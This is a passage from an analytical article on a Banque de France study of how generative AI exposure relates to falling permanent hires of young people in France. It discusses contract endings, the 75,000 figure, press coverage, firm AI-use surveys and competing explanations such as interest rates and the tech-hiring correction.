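At this age, permanent contracts end in four main ways. The employee can resign, usually without a right to unemployment benefit. The employer can dismiss the employee. The two can sign an agreed termination (*rupture conventionnelle*), in which the employer pays severance and the employee can claim benefit. Either side can also end the contract during the trial period, which lasts up to four months for managers and professionals, or eight with a renewal.

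Employers have to give the reason for each ending in their payroll declarations, so the researchers could have counted the four separately. But the 23% and 6% cover all permanent-contract endings, and neither the Banque de France summary nor Le Monde Informatique splits them by reason.

Total contract endings can fall even when dismissals rise. Suppose monthly resignations fall from 50 to 28 and trial-period endings from 15 to 11, while agreed terminations stay at 15 and dismissals rise from 10 to 15. Total endings then fall by 23%, from 90 to 69, although dismissals have risen by half. Atlantico's headline that AI is not laying off young people "(yet)" is plausible, but only a count of dismissals could confirm it.

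Resignations probably account for much of the fall, because they were unusually common at the start. Dares counted a record of nearly 520,000 resignations a quarter in late 2021 and early 2022, about 470,000 of them from permanent contracts. A return to ordinary levels would have reduced contract endings in all occupations, but it would explain the 17-point difference only if the earlier wave had been larger in the most exposed ones.

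### Why hires and endings fall together

Part of the fall in contract endings follows automatically from the fall in hires, since new recruits are the most likely to leave. Dares found that more than a third (36%) of the permanent contracts that began in 2011 ended within a year. If employers make 100 hires a month, about 36 of the contracts that end each month are less than a year old. A 28.3% drop in hires removes about 10 of those endings, even if everyone is as likely to leave as before. Out of 90 monthly endings, that is 11%, or about half of the 23% fall. The same calculation for the least exposed occupations gives 3%, again half of the 6% fall.

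Le Monde Informatique interprets the figures as employees leaving their jobs less often. That may well be true, but if there are fewer recent recruits, part of the fall in contract endings comes from having fewer people who could leave.

The rest can come from a loop between departures and vacancies. Fewer resignations mean fewer openings, and fewer openings mean fewer resignations because most people wait for another offer before they resign. Le Monde Informatique describes the first half of this loop, in which slower staff turnover leaves young candidates fewer opportunities.

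A small change in the number of new jobs can therefore have a larger effect on hires. Suppose half of all hires go to people who already have a permanent job, and their old employers replace four out of five of them. Filling one new job takes one hire, which leads to an average of 0.4 further hires, each of which leads to another 0.4, and so on, for a total of 1.67 hires and 0.83 contract endings. If firms cancel 100 new jobs, there will be 167 fewer hires and 83 fewer endings.

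AI could also shorten this chain even if firms created as many new jobs as before. If the old employers used software to cover some of the work and replaced only three out of five leavers, each new job would lead to 1.43 hires instead of 1.67. Hires and endings would both fall by 14%.

The two percentages are not enough to tell where the loop began. Firms may have stopped opening junior posts because of AI, leaving young employees nowhere to move. Or employees may have become more cautious about changing jobs in a weak economy, so firms had fewer people to replace. Monthly figures could help if one series clearly turned before the other, but the two may move too closely together to tell.

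### Hires minus endings

Suppose each group of occupations began with 100 hires and 90 endings a month. Applying the reported declines gives these results:

| | Hires a month | Endings a month | Permanent employees added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either group, November 2022 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Most exposed, March 2026 | 71.7 | 69.3 | 2.4 |
| Least exposed, March 2026 | 92.5 | 84.6 | 7.9 |

Employment still grows in both the most and the least exposed occupations, but much more slowly in the most exposed. Each month, these have 20.8 fewer hires than the least exposed and 15.3 fewer contract endings, so they add 5.5 fewer employees. The lower number of endings offsets nearly three-quarters of the gap in hires.

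The starting ratio of 90 endings to 100 hires is invented. With 95 endings, the most exposed group would lose 1.5 employees a month instead of growing, while the least exposed would gain 3.2. The most exposed group shrinks if it started with more than about 93 endings per 100 hires, and the least exposed shrinks if it started with more than about 98.

Birthdays also change the number of young permanent employees. A permanent employee who turns 30 leaves the age group without a contract ending, and one who turns 21 joins it without a new hire. More permanent employees turn 30 than turn 21, so hires have to exceed endings to keep the number steady. If birthdays remove a net 7 people a month in the example, the number was growing by 3 a month before ChatGPT. By March 2026, it would be falling by 4.6 a month in the most exposed occupations and growing by 0.9 a month in the least exposed.

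### Two ways to arrive at 75,000

The estimate of about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year does not appear in the Bank's summary. Le Monde Informatique reports it without showing the calculation. The number could be calculated in two obvious ways, which imply different levels of hiring before ChatGPT.

| What the 75,000 would measure | Calculation | Implied hires a year before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
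| The whole fall in the most exposed occupations | 75,000 / 0.283 | about 265,000 |
| The part of the fall beyond that in the least exposed occupations | 75,000 / 0.208 | about 361,000 |

The choice affects how much of the fall can be linked to AI. If 75,000 is the whole fall, about 20,000 of it matches the decline in occupations where generative AI can do little, and only about 55,000 is related to exposure. If 75,000 is the excess over that decline, the whole fall is about 102,000 hires a year.

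Le Monde Informatique writes that the most exposed occupations have recorded about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year since ChatGPT's launch. This sounds more like the whole fall in hires than the excess over a comparison group. But economists usually set up a comparison group to estimate that excess, so the wording of a news article isn't enough to establish which of the two the figure measures.

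The phrase "a year" is also ambiguous. The table's calculations use the declines reached by March 2026, but the researchers may have averaged over the whole period since November 2022. If the decline built up steadily, its average would be about half its final size. An average shortfall of 75,000 a year would then imply about 530,000 hires a year before ChatGPT if the figure measures the whole fall, and about 721,000 if it measures the excess.

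The number of permanent hires of 21-to-29-year-olds in the most exposed occupations in the year before ChatGPT would help show whether the figure of 75,000 is the whole fall or only the excess. A count near 265,000 would suggest the whole fall, and one near 361,000 the excess.

### Missing hires, lost jobs and unemployed people

On either derivation, the effect on the number of jobs is much smaller than 75,000, because contract endings fell too. If there were 90 endings per 100 hires at the start, the full fall of 75,000 hires would come with about 55,000 fewer endings, and permanent employment would grow by about 20,000 a year less than before. Measured as an excess over the least exposed occupations, the result is also about 20,000. With only 70 endings per 100 hires, it would be about 32,000. These are rough estimates based on an assumed ratio of endings to hires.

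Confusing hires with jobs leads to a larger error when the yearly figures are added up. Three years at 75,000 would make 225,000 missing hires but fewer missing jobs, because the same post can be filled more than once. For example, if a bank would have hired a junior analyst in 2023 and replaced that person in 2024, but never opened the post, two hires would be missing but only one job.

The 75,000 fewer hires do not mean 75,000 more unemployed people. If half of the hires would have gone to people who already had permanent jobs, about 37,500 of them would have been job changes. Those employees may have missed a pay rise or a better post, but they still have work. A graduate who finds no permanent job may accept a fixed-term contract, start freelancing, move into an occupation less exposed to AI or stay at university. INSEE counts people as unemployed only if they have no work, are looking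 for it and could start soon, so it would not normally count these graduates.

The figure also excludes some of the harm. A translation graduate who takes a permanent job in a shop counts as a permanent hire and is not unemployed, even if the job pays less and does not use the degree.

### How the press reported the figure

Several headlines made claims like Clubic's that AI "destroyed" 75,000 permanent contracts a year. Delacroix (2026), in *L'IA vole 75 000 emplois par an aux jeunes diplômés*, says AI "steals" 75,000 jobs a year from young graduates and describes them as a yearly loss of permanent contracts. Both verbs are wrong because the researchers wrote about a fall in hires, not the loss of jobs that people already held.

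"Graduates" is a mistake too. The study covers everyone aged 21 to 29 in the chosen occupations, with or without a degree.

Delacroix also writes that the Bank analysed data from Pôle emploi, the former name of France Travail, and established a direct link between the use of AI tools and the fall in recruitment. France Travail supplied the catalogue of occupations, but the data on hires came from administrative records of labour movements. More importantly, the comparison of hires ranks occupations by what AI could do in them, not by how much anyone uses it, so it cannot establish a link between use and recruitment.

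Delacroix adds that experienced people are replacing juniors. Some firms may be doing this, but the study's age comparison is weak support for it. Older recruits also did slightly worse in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, by 3.8 points. If firms were replacing juniors on a large scale, one might expect older recruits to do better in the most exposed occupations.

Some coverage was more careful. The summary of Actu Alt Plus' *L’IA va-t-elle supprimer des emplois ?* (2026) reports no mass layoffs in France but 28% fewer permanent contracts for young people in the most exposed occupations. Without the word "hires", though, readers could think that the number of young people holding such contracts had dropped by 28%.

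An accurate sentence about the 75,000 figure would be: "The researchers estimate that, since ChatGPT's launch, the occupations most exposed to generative AI have had a shortfall of about 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29." The shortfall may be relative to hiring before ChatGPT or to the level these occupations would have reached if they had followed the least exposed ones, and the sentence is accurate in either case. It also doesn't specify how much of the shortfall is due to AI.

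Readers may also confuse the 75,000 with a similar number that does describe lost jobs. The French jobseekers' charity *Solidarités nouvelles face au chômage* (SNC, 2026) reports that private-sector firms had 80,000 fewer employees in July 2026 than a year earlier. That figure is a net change, hires minus contract endings, and covers every age and occupation. About half of the loss was in farming, manufacturing and construction, where much of the work is physical. The two numbers are close by coincidence, and the 75,000 missing hires do not explain the 80,000 lost jobs.

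## Comparing firms that use AI intensively with other firms

The comparison of occupations doesn't measure firms' actual use of AI, so the researchers also compared firms by how much they use it. According to Le Monde Informatique, they combined administrative records of hires and contract endings with a Banque de France survey on firms' use of AI. Total employment did not clearly differ between firms that reported intensive use and other firms.

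### Which firms answered the survey

Genre and Parpais (2026) describe the survey in *AI is gaining ground in French firms*. Between 25 February and 3 April 2026, the Bank questioned some 7,000 firms that already took part in its Monthly Business Survey. The results cover firms with 20 or more employees in manufacturing, construction and market services, excluding shops, wholesalers, banks and insurers. Genre and Parpais adjusted the answers to match the real mix of sizes and sectors among these firms. Firms of these sizes and in these sectors make up about half of the French economy.

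The hiring records very probably cover more employers than the survey does. A 24-year-old who joins a bank as an analyst and a recruit at a translation agency with eight employees both count among the hires in exposed occupations, but their employers are outside the survey. If AI has mainly reduced hiring at banks or very small firms, the comparison of firms will not show it.

### Experimental, limited and intensive use

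For each technology, firms chose one of five answers: intensive use, limited use, experimental use, no use yet but plans to start by the end of 2026, or no use. The questionnaire does not define "intensive" by hours, spending or number of staff, so each firm judged for itself. A software company where every programmer works with AI might answer "limited" because its competitors use it more, while a builder might answer "intensive" because its office drafts all its quotes with ChatGPT. These inconsistent answers put some firms in the wrong group, which tends to make any real difference in employment between the groups look smaller.

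In all, 67% of firms used generative AI at one of the three levels. The share ranged from 64% among firms with 20 to 49 employees to 83% among those with 1,000 or more. Most users described their use as experimental or limited. Genre and Parpais show the overall share of intensive users in a chart without a figure, but they give figures for several sectors.

| Sector | Firms using generative AI intensively |
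|---|---|
| Information and communication | 33% |
| Professional, scientific and technical activities | 17% |
| Transport equipment manufacturing | 14% |
| Chemicals and pharmaceuticals | 10% |
| All manufacturing | 6% |

In the information and communication sector, which includes software companies and publishers, 91% of firms use generative AI in some form. Even there, two-thirds do not use it intensively.

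Among firms that use generative AI, 85% have tools that write text. About a third use image, audio or video tools, a third use assistants that answer employees or customers, and a quarter use more specialised tools such as coding software and AI agents. The Bank also asked these firms which one area they use AI in most. Customer relations and sales was named by 28.5%, internal administration by 27.5%, production by 14.2%, and accounting and finance by 12.7%. In total, 74% mainly use AI in support functions, which include human resources and all of the areas above except production.

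This is some evidence that exposure and use go together, since support functions employ many of the secretaries, accountants and administrative staff who rank near the top for exposure. But a firm whose secretaries draft letters with a chatbot has changed much less than one that has reorganised its work around AI. Deeper use is more common in information and communication, where 55% of users apply AI mainly in production or in research and development.

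The Bank asked separately about older, non-generative AI, such as software that recognises images or predicts demand, and found that 35% of firms use it. The summary of the October study refers only to "intensive AI use", so the intensive users may include firms such as a car maker that uses image recognition to spot faulty parts but hardly uses chatbots. Hiring at such firms would be little evidence of how generative AI affects office jobs.

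### Use in France and in the rest of the euro area

French firms report less AI use than their neighbours, although the figure of 67% sounds high. Mouabbi and Stumpner (2026), in *An AI Adoption Gap Among French Firms?*, used a European Central Bank survey of 4,968 firms, 625 of them French, from late 2025. In France, 23% of firms reported moderate or significant AI use, compared with 39% in the euro area as a whole, 46% in Germany, 44% in Spain and 27% in Italy.

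The 23% and 67% figures are compatible because the European figure leaves out infrequent use, while the Bank's includes firms that are only experimenting. The European survey also includes firms with fewer than 10 employees, which tend to use AI less.

French firms of every size use AI less than their euro area counterparts. The gap is widest among firms with more than 250 employees, where 22% report moderate or significant use in France, compared with 46% in the euro area. In services, the shares are 31% and 40%. French firms are somewhat more likely to cite data, privacy or ethical concerns as a reason for limited use, and less likely to cite a lack of skills, but Mouabbi and Stumpner found no clear factor that explains the gap.

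### From survey answers to employment records

Every French firm has a nine-digit identification number, the SIREN, which appears in its payroll declarations. The researchers very probably used it to link each firm's survey answers to its employment records. They would then know how many people each firm employed in every month since 2019, but its AI use only for early 2026.

The study probably compared changes in employment rather than raw numbers of employees, although its English summary refers to "employment levels". Large firms are more likely to use AI, so intensive users probably had more employees on average even before ChatGPT. Economists usually set each firm's employment to 100 at a starting date and compare the later changes, ideally among firms of similar size in the same sector. If intensive users grew from an average of 200 employees to 210 and other firms from 80 to 84, the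 comparison would show no difference, because both groups grew by 5%.

The Banque de France summary gives no margin of error for the result. A rough calculation assumes that 700 of the 7,000 firms are intensive users and that firms' employment growth since 2022 has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, meaning that about two-thirds of firms are within 30 points of the average. The difference in average growth between the two groups would then have a 95% margin of error of about ±2.3 points. With a margin that wide, the researchers could not have distinguished a 1% or 2% reduction in employment at intensive users from chance. Controls for size and sector could narrow the margin.

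### How young people's hires can fall while total employment does not

A consulting firm with 1,000 employees might normally make 50 permanent hires a year of people in their twenties in the most exposed occupations. If AI reduced these hires by 22.5%, the shortfall in March 2026 relative to the least exposed occupations, the firm would hire 11 fewer young people a year. If the shortfall grew steadily from zero after November 2022, it would total about 19 people by March 2026, or 1.9% of the workforce. That is already within the margin of error of the rough calculation, and the fall in contract endings would offset part of it.

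The firm could also hire ten experienced consultants instead of ten graduates without changing its total employment. The 3.8-point gap that Journal du Net quotes for older recruits makes a large shift like this unlikely across all employers, but it could still have happened at intensive users, since they are a minority of firms.

The researchers could check both possibilities in the hiring records. For firms that use AI intensively, however, the Bank's summary reports only total employment, not hires of young people, which would connect the comparison of firms to the comparison of occupations. If young people's hires in exposed occupations had fallen much more at these firms than at similar firms, the case for AI as the cause would be considerably stronger.

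### Whether intensive users could explain the whole shortfall

Intensive users may be too few to account for the fall in hires. Suppose they normally make a third of young people's permanent hires in the most exposed occupations, and AI has had no effect on hiring anywhere else. They would have to cut these hires by 67.5% to produce an overall shortfall of 22.5%. At the consulting firm, that would mean 34 fewer young recruits a year, or 3.4% of the workforce, which would be much easier to detect in total employment. If intensive users normally made only a fifth of the hires, they could not produce the shortfall even if they hired no young people.

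The result on total employment is therefore evidence against the idea that the heaviest users of AI caused the whole shortfall. It is weaker evidence against AI as a cause in general, because AI can also reduce hiring at other firms. Many of these firms make limited use of AI, and even a firm that hardly uses it today may already be delaying junior hires because of it. A translation agency can lose orders because its clients now use ChatGPT, whether or not the agency does.

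In all these cases, AI also reduces hiring in the comparison group, so the difference between the two groups of firms understates AI's effect. But a general slump in office hiring would look much the same, since it would also affect both groups.

### Firms that were already growing

Firms choose whether to use AI, and those that do may already have been doing better. Mouabbi and Stumpner cite a study by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues that used French data for 2018 to 2020, before ChatGPT was released. Firms that adopted AI tended to be larger and more productive, and adoption was associated with faster employment growth.

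If firms that use AI intensively were already growing faster than other firms before ChatGPT, that could hide a later loss of jobs. Suppose employment was growing by 3% a year at future intensive users before November 2022 and by 1% at other firms. If both groups then grew by 1% a year, a comparison of growth since November 2022 would show no difference, although intensive users' annual growth had fallen by 2 percentage points. The researchers can check employment records from before November 2022 for such a difference in growth.

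The bias can also go in the other direction. Intensive use is most common in information and communication, where many software companies recruited heavily in 2021 and 2022, then cut back as interest rates rose. Intensive users as a group would then have grown less after 2022 even if AI had no effect on their employment. Comparing software companies only with each other would remove much of this bias.

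The comparison leaves out firms that closed. For example, an agency that went bankrupt in 2024 because its clients had switched to AI could not answer a survey in 2026, so its lost jobs appear in neither group.

### An earlier French study with a similar pattern

Aghion, Bergeaud, Bunel and Delbouve reported in July 2025 that French firms that recruited AI specialists had raised their total employment, while job creation had fallen in exposed occupations. The October 2026 study, which Bergeaud and Bunel wrote with three other economists, also found less hiring in exposed occupations but no fall in total employment at the firms most involved with AI.

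A firm can easily add jobs overall while cutting them in occupations exposed to AI. Suppose a company has 40 employees in exposed occupations and 160 in others. If AI helps it win customers, it might cut the first group to 36 and expand the second to 172. Total employment rises from 200 to 208, but a graduate has less chance of finding an exposed job there.

Recruiting specialists is a stricter test of AI use than answering "intensive" in a survey because it requires substantial spending. The hiring date also gives an idea of when the firm became serious about AI. But this test mostly identifies firms that build or adapt AI themselves, and it would miss an accounting firm that uses a chatbot all day but recruits no specialists. Firms that can afford specialists are also more likely to be expanding regardless of AI. This may partly explain why the 2025 study found a rise in total employment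 while the 2026 study found no clear difference.

Growth at firms that use AI does not guarantee growth in the economy either, because, as Mouabbi and Stumpner point out, these firms might expand at the expense of others. If a design agency that uses AI hires ten people after taking clients from a rival that lays off twelve, the comparison shows AI users doing better, although the economy has lost two jobs.

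### Intensive use in 2026 and use in 2023

The survey answers describe AI use in early 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release. A firm that answered "intensive" may have started in 2023 or a few months before the survey, and the questionnaire has no question about when it started.

Much of this use is probably recent. In the European Central Bank's survey of spring 2025, euro-area firms reported that AI had made up 1.8% of their investment over the previous twelve months. In a second survey at the end of the year, they planned to devote 9.1% of the next year's investment to it. The share of firms investing in AI rose from 30% to 79% between the two surveys, and Mouabbi and Stumpner describe similar patterns in France. The 9.1% figure is for planned rather than actual spending, but an increase this large suggests that many firms were only starting to invest seriously in 2025.

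If so, AI has had little time to change total employment at these firms. If intensive use reduced a firm's employment by 2% a year, a firm that had used AI intensively for three years would have about 6% fewer employees than otherwise, but one that started a year ago would have only 2% fewer. If most intensive users started recently, the average difference would be close to 2%, which might be too small to detect.

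The researchers cannot tell from the Bank's survey when each firm started using AI. They could look for firms that also answered INSEE's earlier technology surveys, although only some firms would appear in both. Danish researchers had these dates. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) found that employment at firms that adopted AI in 2023 had fallen below its earlier trend by late 2025.

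### What firms report and expect

The Bank also asked firms how AI had affected them over the past three years and how they expected it to affect them over the next three. For employment and prices, Genre and Parpais give a net balance, the share of firms reporting an increase minus the share reporting a decrease.

| | Past three years (firms using generative AI) | Next three years (firms using AI or planning to in 2026) |
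|---|---|---|
| Firms with a productivity gain | 31% | 60% |
| Firms with a significant productivity gain | 6% | 17% |
| Number of employees, net balance | −2 points | −14 points |
| Selling prices, net balance | +3 points | +6 points |

The balance of −2 points is consistent with the lack of a clear difference in total employment. It provides little evidence about young people's hires, because a growing firm that no longer recruits junior analysts could truthfully answer that AI has made little or no difference to the size of its workforce. Managers may also not know what they would have done without AI.

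Over the next three years, 21% of firms expect AI to reduce their workforce and 7% expect an increase. Nearly all of the 21% expect a moderate reduction, and only 2% of firms expect a significant one. These are shares of firms, not of jobs. If all firms were the same size, and a moderate change were 5% and a significant one 15%, total employment would fall by about 0.9% over the three years. If firms made this reduction by not replacing people who leave, most of it would again come from fewer hires.

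The answers on prices also matter for employment, since lower prices are one way AI could lead to extra hiring. More firms expect AI to raise their prices than to lower them, but Genre and Parpais consider it possible that firms will still attract customers through better quality or faster delivery.

In the European survey, Mouabbi and Stumpner found that industry and services firms that use AI more tend to expect faster employment growth over the next year, which seems to contradict the Banque de France's finding. They found no clear relationship in construction and trade. They warn that the pattern is not evidence that AI creates jobs. The European survey asked how employment would change for any reason, whereas the Banque de France asked how AI would affect it. A software company could expect its workforce to grow by 5% and also believe that it would have grown by 6% without AI.

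## Testing other explanations for the fall in hires

French hiring changed in many other ways around the time of ChatGPT's release, so the 20.8-point exposure gap could have causes other than AI. Each alternative explanation implies a different pattern of which age groups and occupations lost hires, and when.

| Explanation | Age groups affected | Occupations affected | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
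| Unusually high hiring in November 2022 | Mainly young people, if they gained most from the boom | Those that grew most in 2021 and 2022 | A quick fall, then a stable level near that of 2019 |
| Higher interest rates and slow growth | Young people first | Construction and manufacturing as well as office work | Worst in 2023 and 2024, and again as growth weakened |
| Correction in technology hiring | Mainly young people | IT | From late 2022 until firms have shed their surplus staff |
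| Apprenticeship subsidies | Almost only people under 30 | Office jobs with many apprentices | From 2020, and again when subsidies change |
| Outsourcing of remote work | Beginners, if firms send routine work abroad | Any job that people can do remotely | Gradually from 2020 |
| More graduates | Young people | Those that graduates want most | As larger cohorts finish their studies |
| Generative AI | Young people, if it does beginners' tasks | In line with exposure | Growing as firms adopt it |

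### November 2022 as the starting point

French employers were recruiting heavily in 2022, partly to replace the record number of people who had resigned. If the boom was stronger in exposed occupations, some of the later fall in hires there was a return to normal.

This would explain the whole gap only if hires in the most exposed occupations had grown about 29% more than in the least exposed between 2019 and November 2022. For example, if hires had risen from 100 to 135 in the most exposed occupations and from 100 to 105 in the least exposed, the later falls of 28.3% and 7.5% would have brought both groups to about 97 in March 2026. If hires in the most exposed occupations had risen only to 120, they would have fallen to 86, 11 points below the least exposed.

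The Banque de France summary gives only the change since the end of 2022. If hiring was booming then, the later fall could be a return to normal. Setting the 2019 average to 100 would show how much of the gap comes from the choice of base month. Hires were still low in March 2026, but that is not evidence against a boom, because hires would stay at their normal level after one ended. A fall well below the 2019 level, or a gap that kept widening through 2025, would be evidence against it.

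Hires in the most exposed occupations may already have been falling relative to the least exposed before November 2022, and the summary contains no result on whether they were. If they had been falling by 3% a year, that trend alone would have produced a shortfall of about 10% by March 2026. AI or some other new cause would then have to explain a further 14%, not the full 22.5%.

The boom may also have created a trend in the other direction, with hires rising faster in exposed occupations until late 2022. AI has done more harm than the gap suggests if that lead would otherwise have kept growing, and less if it was temporary. It is hard to tell which from the French records, because 2019 is their only ordinary year before ChatGPT.

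### Higher interest rates and slower growth

The European Central Bank raised its deposit rate from −0.5% in July 2022 to 4% in September 2023, so credit became expensive just as ChatGPT was spreading. Economic slowdowns usually hurt people at the start of their careers first.

But expensive credit also hurts builders and manufacturers, who employ many people in occupations with little exposure to AI. Higher rates should therefore have reduced hires in both more and less exposed occupations. About half of the 80,000 private-sector jobs that France lost in the year to July 2026 were in farming, manufacturing and construction, so the slowdown also affected physical work.

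Interest rates also fit the timing poorly. The central bank began cutting them in June 2024 and had halved them to 2% a year later. Firms can take a year or more to respond, but if rates were the main cause, the gap should have begun to close by March 2026.

Slow growth lasted longer. French unemployment rose by 0.6 points over 2025 to 7.9%, according to OFCE (2026), an economic research institute at the university Sciences Po. This added 224,000 people to the unemployed, an increase comparable to that of 2012. A weak economy can widen the exposure gap if firms save on office work first. For example, a food company with falling sales still needs people to run its production lines, but it can cancel a market study or an advertising campaign. There would then be fewer openings for consultants and analysts because of the slowdown, and someone comparing occupations would mistakenly link the loss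 to AI.

### The correction in technology hiring

Technology companies in many countries recruited too many people during the pandemic and then cut back. This could produce a gap in hires between jobs more and less exposed to AI, because programming is a task AI does well.

The best French evidence comes from INSEE's March 2026 study of France and the United States, *With the rise of generative artificial intelligence, digital investment is contributing more*. In France, employment in IT and information services has been falling since 2023, after about 20 years of steady growth. The sector's value added (the value of what it produces minus what it buys from other firms) has kept growing steadily. In the United States, employment in computer systems design fell by 1.2% in 2024 and 1.6% in 2025, while output per employee rose, as in France.

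The French decline is almost entirely among young people. INSEE separated employees aged 15 to 29 from older ones and excluded those on work-study contracts, which are mostly apprenticeships.

| French sector | Employees aged 15–29, change over 2025 | All employees, change from late 2023 to late 2025 | Part of that change due to ages 15–29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT and information services | −7.4% | −3.0% | −3.8 points |
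| Publishing | −5.8% | −1.8% | −1.7 points |
| Head offices and management consulting | −3.7% | Upward trend | −1.0 point |

Total employment in the private sector outside farming fell by only 0.7% over 2025.

In IT, employees aged 30 to 54 added 1.4 points to the sector's employment while young people subtracted 3.8. This doesn't necessarily mean firms replaced juniors with experienced recruits, because programmers who turn 30 move into the older group without changing jobs.

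The decline began so early that it is hard to reconcile with the view that AI replaced these workers. Few French firms can have been using generative AI seriously in 2023. INSEE found that even in 2024 only 10% of firms used any kind of AI, although the share was 42% in information and communications. A correction explains the early start more easily. INSEE notes that business investment in IT equipment and software in the United States stalled in 2023 and 2024 as financing became harder to obtain.

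Steady value added rules out a simple collapse in demand for IT services. It is consistent with AI letting fewer programmers do the same work, but also with earlier over-hiring. A company that recruited 120 programmers in 2022 for work that needed 100 can let 20 leave without producing any less. If over-hiring is the cause, employment should start to follow activity again once the surplus staff have gone, but if AI is the cause, the gap between employment and activity could keep widening.

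Hires also fell in publishing and consulting, which suggests that the problem extends beyond IT. Publishing is the weaker evidence because the official French category includes software publishers as well as publishers of books and newspapers. Consulting is stronger evidence, though it too grew quickly after the pandemic.

### Whether the gap survives without IT

IT may still account for much of the exposure gap, because it recruits many young people on permanent contracts. The Bank's summary gives no figure that excludes IT occupations, but a simple calculation can put an upper limit on how much of the gap they could explain.

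Hires fell by 28.3% in the highly exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed group. If IT hires had halved and hires in the other highly exposed occupations had fallen by just 7.5%, IT would need to have made up 49% of the highly exposed group's hires in November 2022 to produce the 28.3% fall. Even if IT firms and departments had stopped hiring young people altogether, IT's share would need to have been at least 22.5%.

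A share near half is unlikely if the group resembles the ranking Loupia reports, in which accounting, administrative and secretarial staff come first among 4.5 million highly exposed employees. The IT and information services sector accounts for only 3% of private-sector employees, although other industries employ programmers too.

A smaller IT share would still matter. If IT made up a fifth of the group's hires and those hires halved, hires in the remaining occupations would have fallen by about 23%, and the gap without IT would be 15 points instead of 20.8. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) ran this kind of check on American payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* and still found a relative fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations after excluding technology firms.

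### Apprenticeship subsidies

If subsidised apprentices replaced junior employees, that would fit the age pattern unusually well, because apprenticeships are generally open only to people under 30. It would also fit the occupations, since many apprentices train in office jobs.

The dates fit the apprenticeship explanation less well. The government introduced its large hiring bonus in 2020, paying up to €8,000 for an adult apprentice. It set a single rate of €6,000 in 2023, then cut this in February 2025 to €5,000 for firms with fewer than 250 employees and €2,000 for most larger ones. Much of the growth in apprenticeships therefore came before ChatGPT. If apprentices were replacing juniors, permanent hires in these occupations should already have been weakening in 2021 and 2022, although the general boom may have hidden the decline.

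INSEE's figures for IT allow a more direct test of whether apprentices replaced junior employees. Total employment fell by 3.0% between late 2023 and late 2025, with young people outside work-study contracts subtracting 3.8 points and people aged 30 to 54 adding 1.4. The only other groups, people on work-study contracts and employees aged 55 or over, must therefore have subtracted about 0.6 points between them. If apprentices had taken even half of the places that other young people lost, they would have added 1.9 points, and employees aged 55 or over would have had to subtract 2.5, a very large fall for such a small group. Apprentices almost certainly did not replace junior employees on a large scale in IT over this period.

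In accounting and marketing, lower apprenticeship subsidies may also have begun to reduce permanent hires by leaving firms with fewer apprentices to keep on after training. But most apprenticeship contracts last at least a year, so the February 2025 cut can explain very little of a fall measured in March 2026.

### Outsourcing and remote work

Firms learned to manage remote staff during the pandemic, so an employer in Lyon may now be more willing to hire an analyst in Lisbon or Tunis. Outsourcing should reduce hires in any job that people can do remotely. It would affect beginners most if firms sent routine work abroad and kept the people who deal with clients.

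INSEE's value-added figures are some evidence against outsourcing abroad as the explanation in IT. Suppose a French company sells software for €100, of which €80 pays its French programmers and €20 is profit. It then sends a quarter of the programming abroad at half the cost. French employment falls by 25%, and value added falls from €100 to €90, because the company now buys €10 of work from outside France. Widespread outsourcing should therefore have slowed growth in the sector's value added, but value added kept growing steadily. Strong demand could have hidden the effect, and the figures cover only IT, while customer support, translation and bookkeeping are also easy to outsource.

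Remote work could reduce junior hiring without sending any jobs abroad. *Les jeunes diplômés affirment que l'IA pèse déjà sur le recrutement*, an article on the technology site Developpez.com, reports that 47% of young people blame AI for the loss of entry-level posts, while some economists blame remote work because it makes inexperienced recruits harder to train. Trainees at home may struggle alone with questions they could have asked a colleague at the next desk. Experienced recruits need less help, which would explain why older people's hires have held up better.

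Both explanations have a timing problem. French offices shifted abruptly to remote work in 2020, more than two years before the study's dividing date. Firms may have needed several years to discover the costs or find suppliers abroad, but remote work gives no particular reason to expect a change in late 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that their American result also held when they left out occupations that people can do remotely, which is evidence that exposure to AI matters separately from remote work in the United States.

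### Larger cohorts of graduates

OFCE found that unemployment among 15-to-24-year-olds in France rose by 2.8 points over 2025, to 21.5%, mainly because more of them entered the labour market. The share of this age group in work or looking for it grew by 1.9 points, while the share in work grew by only 0.4 points.

This helps explain why graduates find the search so hard, but it doesn't explain the fall in hires well. If 120 people instead of 100 apply for ten posts, the firm still makes ten hires. A larger choice of candidates may even increase hires by making posts easier to fill. And if the additional graduates all want office jobs, hires in exposed occupations should hold up better than elsewhere, but they held up worse.

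### The case for AI

No other single explanation accounts for the age, occupation and timing of the fall as well as AI does. The gap is much larger for people in their twenties than for older recruits, and it is between groups that the researchers defined by tasks, not by industry or past growth. The gap remained in March 2026, after interest rates had fallen and more than three years into the technology correction.

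But several of these other explanations could be true at once. Apprenticeships might explain part of the age pattern, the technology correction might explain the early start, and weak demand for consultants might explain the fall in later years. AI is a simpler explanation and probably contributed to the gap, but it could account for anything from a small part of the gap to most of it.

French firms were slow to adopt AI, but this does not rule it out as a major cause. AI can reduce junior hiring well before firms use it everywhere, because small savings in beginners' work have a large effect on recruitment. INSEE cites research concluding that AI tends to replace entry-level tasks and complement the work of experienced staff.

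A hypothetical team has eight senior analysts and four juniors. Each junior leaves the team after two years, so the firm normally recruits two a year. If software saves a quarter of the juniors' time, the team needs only three. In the first year, the firm recruits one junior instead of two. Hires fall by half, although the team has shrunk by only 8% and nobody has lost a job. Hires then recover to an average of 1.5 a year, 25% below their old level.

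The same arithmetic also magnifies the effect that a slump in orders has on hires. So it shows only that slow adoption is compatible with a large fall in hires, and that some of the fall could be temporary.

Employers may also delay hiring because they expect that AI could soon do the work. Suppose a permanent recruit would bring in €3,000 more than they cost in the first year. By the end of that year, the firm will know whether AI can do most of the job. If it can, ending the contract will cost €15,000 in notice, severance and management time. Hiring now is worthwhile if the chance of this is 10%, because the expected cost is €1,500, but at 30% the expected cost rises to €4,500 and the firm does better to wait.

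In this example, a change in expectations stops the hire without the firm using any AI. A speaker at the Assemblée nationale hearing similarly said that only a third of American firms had tried a project with AI agents, but that the prospect of such systems made a labour market shock more credible.

### French economists and officials on the cause

The study's summary does not claim that AI caused the gap, but the headline of Atlantico's October interview with co-author Antoine Bertheau, a senior research economist at the Banque de France, presents AI as the cause.

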